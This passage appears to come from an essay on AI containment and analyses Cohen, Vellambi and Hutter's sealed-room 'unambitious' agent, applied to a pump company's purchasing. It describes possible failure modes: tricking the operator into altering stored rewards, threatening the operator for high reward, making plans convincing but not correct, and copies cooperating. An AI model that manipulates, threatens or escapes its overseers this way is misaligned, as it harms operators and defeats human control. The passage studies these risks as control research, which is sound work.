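A more drastic design closes every channel to the outside world until the agent's goal has expired. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a theoretical agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Each episode has a fixed number of steps and a time limit. In each step, the agent shows the operator a text of limited length, and the operator types a reply and a reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of zero.

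The agent's only goal is to maximize its reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all its rewards for the episode. Gaining power outside therefore wouldn't increase that reward.

The pump company could use this design by having an operator carry suppliers' quotes into the room. The agent would propose a purchasing plan, the operator would score it and leave, and someone would then place the orders. The agent would not interact with suppliers during the episode, so its incentives would not depend on how fast the outside world runs. Under any of the five counts, they would depend on that speed.

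However, the rewards are stored in the computer's memory, and Cohen and colleagues worry that the agent might trick the operator into starting a process outside that eventually alters this memory. The agent would have a reason to do this if it believed its reward was whatever the memory ended up containing, rather than what the operator typed. Past experience might fit both beliefs equally well.

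Cohen and colleagues' solution is to make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that uses ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra units reduce the weight about a thousandfold. A model in which outside events affect the reward should need more memory, because it has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if this assumption holds, the agent will probably settle permanently on harmless models eventually, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

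The evidence for the assumption is thin. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a longer version of the work, examines the smallest successful neural networks for ten simulated control tasks. A task with two variables needed a network 20 units wide, while two tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. The paper presents this only as preliminary support. The proof also doesn't establish how the agent behaves before it settles on a harmless model. Nobody could run the agent as described, because it would have to consider an enormous range of possible worlds.

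The operator is the remaining channel to the outside world. The agent might threaten to cause harm there unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this a limited danger because the operator could leave and do nothing. This argument is weaker for the pump company, where the operator's job is to act on the agent's proposals.

The agent also has a reason to make its plan convincing, but no direct reason to make it correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the agent, in a later episode, for the best argument against its earlier plan. The 2021 version adds a design in which two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a question and both lose if the door opens early. In another design, the agent earns no reward and tries to improve the operator's predictions of future events.

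*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that this agent might also avoid some of the reasoning that leads successive copies to cooperate, because it plans with only the most probable model of the world. A commenter doubts that this would help if that model were strange, such as one in which the agent is in a simulation.

The pump company's greatest loss would be speed. No operator could carry 28,800 exchanges a day in and out of the room, so the company might have to settle for a few purchasing plans a day. The sealed room also would not stop the company from cornering the market. If the operator gave a high score to a plan to buy up the region's seals, the agent would have a reason to propose it, and the company's other software could carry it out within an hour of the door opening.
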